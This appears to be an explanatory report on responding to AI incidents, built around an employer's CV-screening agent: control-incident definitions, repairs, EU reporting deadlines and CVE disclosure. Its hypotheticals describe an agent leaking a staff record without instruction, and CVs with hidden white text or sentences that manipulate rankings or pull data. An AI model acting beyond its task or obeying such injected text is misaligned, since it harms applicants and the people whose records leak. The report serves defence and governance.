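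The US practices of October 2026 depend on this question. NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, wrote them for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although companies that deploy such agents can use them too. National Law Review explains that the agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes behaviour that comes from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor.

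If a CV contained hidden text asking for the staff record, and the agent sent it, the employer was attacked. If the CV contained no such text and the agent emailed the record to a former employer to check a reference, the agent went beyond its task without any attacker. The email might look identical in both cases, so the employer needs to log the text that the model received.

Whether the leak came from an attack or from an uninstructed action by the agent, the first response is to stop the system, withdraw its access and tell the people whose records leaked. After an attack, investigators then look for other CVs with similar instructions and for the person who wrote them. After an uninstructed action, they look at what the employer asked and allowed the agent to do, and check whether other agents with the same model have behaved similarly.

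The Mitiga executive criticises the definition for leaving out attacks through injections and backdoors, and the whole document for neglecting organisations harmed by an outside agent. The criticism about outside agents is fair, but the omission of attacks is less serious because NIST plans other guidance for them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split the update to its main incident-response guide into two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and the other on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

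#### "Super intelligence" in US documents

The agencies' practices use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier documents would have used "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order directed US executive agencies to make this change in official communications and non-statutory documents. A Russian technology article, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), gives the order's number as 14434.

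In philosophy and AI research, superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond any human's. The US documents don't use it that way, so "SI system" may include ordinary AI. An employer looking for US guidance should search for both terms.

### Repairing a model

The employer should decide in advance which parts of the system it can switch off. Saul (2026), who leads the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers during security incidents, advises preparing a containment decision tree that covers what a company can isolate without stopping its work and what would happen if it did nothing. Japan AISI warns that an organisation that can't see the extent of an incident may suspend far more than necessary. Recruiters could suspend the ranking and still receive applications if the two parts run separately.

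Once the system is contained, the employer has four main repairs, which it can combine.

| Repair | When it helps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | A recent change introduced the fault | The earlier version may have the same weakness |
| Restrict permissions or uses | The attack makes the system disclose data or take an action | It doesn't protect the score |
| Filter inputs or outputs | The attack has a recognisable form | The attacker can reword it |
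| Retrain | The fault comes from the employer's data, and clean data exists | It is slow, may reduce accuracy and may leave a backdoor in place |

Suppose recruiters find the same odd sentence in nine shortlisted CVs. Rolling back to last year's adapter would help only if the sentence doesn't affect that version's scores. The data scientist can check this in minutes by submitting the nine CVs to it. If the base model causes the weakness, both versions will probably have it. A filter can catch the exact sentence the same day, while the team looks for why it works. The employer can then retrain the model with examples in which the sentence has no effect on the score, but must test the new adapter as a new version.

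The choice would be different if an insider had altered the records of past hiring decisions. A filter on new CVs would not help, because the fault is in the training data. The employer would go back to the last adapter trained before the tampering, correct the records and retrain.

Because some weaknesses cannot be completely repaired, Musser and colleagues expect organisations to leave more AI systems running with known flaws and to concentrate on reducing the harm. They add that a repair may not carry over to locally fine-tuned copies of the model. Even if the base model's developer released a better version, the employer would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

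The US practices recommend checking that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting a system, and replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. For the screening system, the testers would resubmit the nine CVs along with reworded versions.

Repairing the model doesn't correct the decisions it has already influenced. The nine applicants displaced nine others, some of whom may have been rejected. The employer should identify every ranking from the affected period and have a recruiter reread the applications near the cut-off.

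### Reporting deadlines

Two EU laws set deadlines for reporting an incident, usually counted from when the company becomes aware of it. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines for manufacturers of digital products, and its *Article 73* page lists those for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available |
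| Cyber Resilience Act | Severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within a month of that notification |
| AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days |
| AI Act | Death of a person | 10 days |
| AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The AI Act's reporting periods are maximums. A provider must normally report as soon as it has established that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and may send an incomplete report first.

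The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines would bind a vendor of screening software, but not the hypothetical employer. If the vendor can't fully remove a prompt-injection weakness, it may be unclear when a "corrective measure" becomes available. The vendor should probably treat the measure as available from the day it restricts the product's permissions.

The AI Act's deadlines will affect the employer once the Act's rules for recruitment systems apply in December 2027. Serious incidents include serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Poisoned data that led the system to reject women could well qualify as a serious incident, because EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring, but one applicant's manipulated CV probably would not.

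Repairs can conflict with the reporting rules. A provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who retrains the model overnight and deletes the old adapter could therefore break the law while trying to help. The employer should save an untouched copy of the system and its logs, suspend the ranking and inform the authority before changing anything.

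The European Commission was due to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025 and published a draft the following month (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single system causes each incident. If an applicant's CV-writing agent and the employer's screening agent together produced a discriminatory result, both companies might think they didn't have to report it.

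EU data-protection law sets a separate deadline. If staff records leaked, the employer would normally have 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority, even if it did not yet know whether the leak was also a serious incident under the AI Act.

### Disclosing flaws in models

Security teams identify known flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) explain that the number lets organisations be confident they are referring to the same flaw. An entry usually identifies the affected product and versions, so a company can check it against its software list and install the repaired version.

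This works well for many flaws in the software around a model. EchoLeak affected an identifiable Microsoft product, which Microsoft could fix. A file loader that runs an attacker's code is also ordinary software with numbered versions.

A weakness learned in training fits the CVE system much less well. Suppose the employer finds a sentence that raises the rank of about one CV in 25. The cause might be the base model, the employer's adapter or a combination of the two. Another company that fine-tuned the same base model might see no effect, or a larger one, so it could not tell from a CVE number whether its own system was affected. A later version might still react to the sentence, but less often, so no version would clearly count as repaired.

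The people who run the CVE programme know about the problem. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers, which covers subjects including prompt injection and unsafe model loading. The group responsible for the playbook emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, and does so for technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined whether the programme was ready for AI by sorting entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving adversarial attacks.

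More AI entries would also add to a growing workload. Participants at a July meeting reported a sharp increase in vulnerability-related work, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

People who find flaws in AI models have no obvious place to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that they covered flaws in the models themselves less consistently than other flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and one form had seven fields while another had 53. Developers need to know the exact model version and how the finder accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the details to a free-text box. The study also found little evidence that AI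 developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

#### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would receive reports in a standard format and pass them on by subject. A developer could subscribe to reports about its own model, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The proposal would also give legal protection to researchers who follow agreed rules, since they may otherwise be sued for testing a company's model without permission.

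Longpre and colleagues built a similar tool, the FLARE-AI form, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. The first two answers determine the later questions, and the third is used to direct such material to the proper authorities. Only six fields are compulsory. The person can then send one machine-readable report to several developers, databases and coordinators, or only download it.

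FLARE-AI would save finders a lot of repeated form-filling, and several of the organisations consulted have agreed to receive its reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, and the screening system's weakness may be one of those. The base model's developer might fix its own version without knowing which employers had built on the old one. Subscriptions by model name would help, because an employer could sign up for reports about its base model on the day it downloaded the model.

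In the meantime, the employer should report the sentence privately to the base model's developer, with the exact version and the measured success rate. It should also publish an address where applicants and researchers can report flaws in its own system.

### Reviews that fail to protect anyone

A reviewer may approve releases without being able to stop them. Suppose the executive at the employer receives the evidence file two days before launch, after recruitment has announced the new system and dismissed the temporary staff who used to read CVs. A refusal would leave nobody to process the applications, so the executive signs with "concerns noted". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee in its criteria for AI companies' safety policies. These are sensible criteria, but a company could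 meet all three and still never delay a product. An auditor can learn more by asking for the last release that somebody refused or changed, and by checking whether the review began while changes were still easy to make.

Who has the power to stop a live system can be just as unclear. FedScoop's commentary describes an exercise in which an analyst detects an intruder using a stolen account but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The employer should give its security engineer written authority to suspend the ranking at night or at the weekend without asking the head of recruitment.

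Other reviews consist of a single test before launch. Suppose the restricted screening system passes in January. In April the IT department installs a routine update to the text-extraction software, and the new version reads white text on a white background again. Because the model hasn't changed, nobody repeats the test. The evidence file still shows 12 successes in 300, but applicants with hidden instructions now succeed as often as they did against the original system.

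A supplier and its customer can also each leave essential testing to the other. An employer that buys a finished product may assume that the vendor tested it against hostile CVs. The vendor may have tested only the standard configuration and assume that each customer will test the permissions it grants to the product. Both can have a signed review even though nobody has tested the system that recruiters use.

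*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests assigning each task to whoever has the information, ability or opportunity to act on it, especially if others have much less. The vendor would therefore investigate the model and its training data, which the employer can't see. The employer would control access to its personnel database and check how recruiters use the rankings. Either could run tests with hostile CVs, so the contract should specify who does. It should also name a contact who answers at any hour. Under the AI Act, a deployer that can't reach the provider takes over the provider's reporting duties, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that 24 hours without an answer counts as being unable to reach the provider.

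A contract can't guarantee that a vendor will fix a flaw quickly. In the ENISA survey, 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. If the vendor may take that long, the employer needs its own way to suspend the ranking and enough recruiters to read applications in the meantime.
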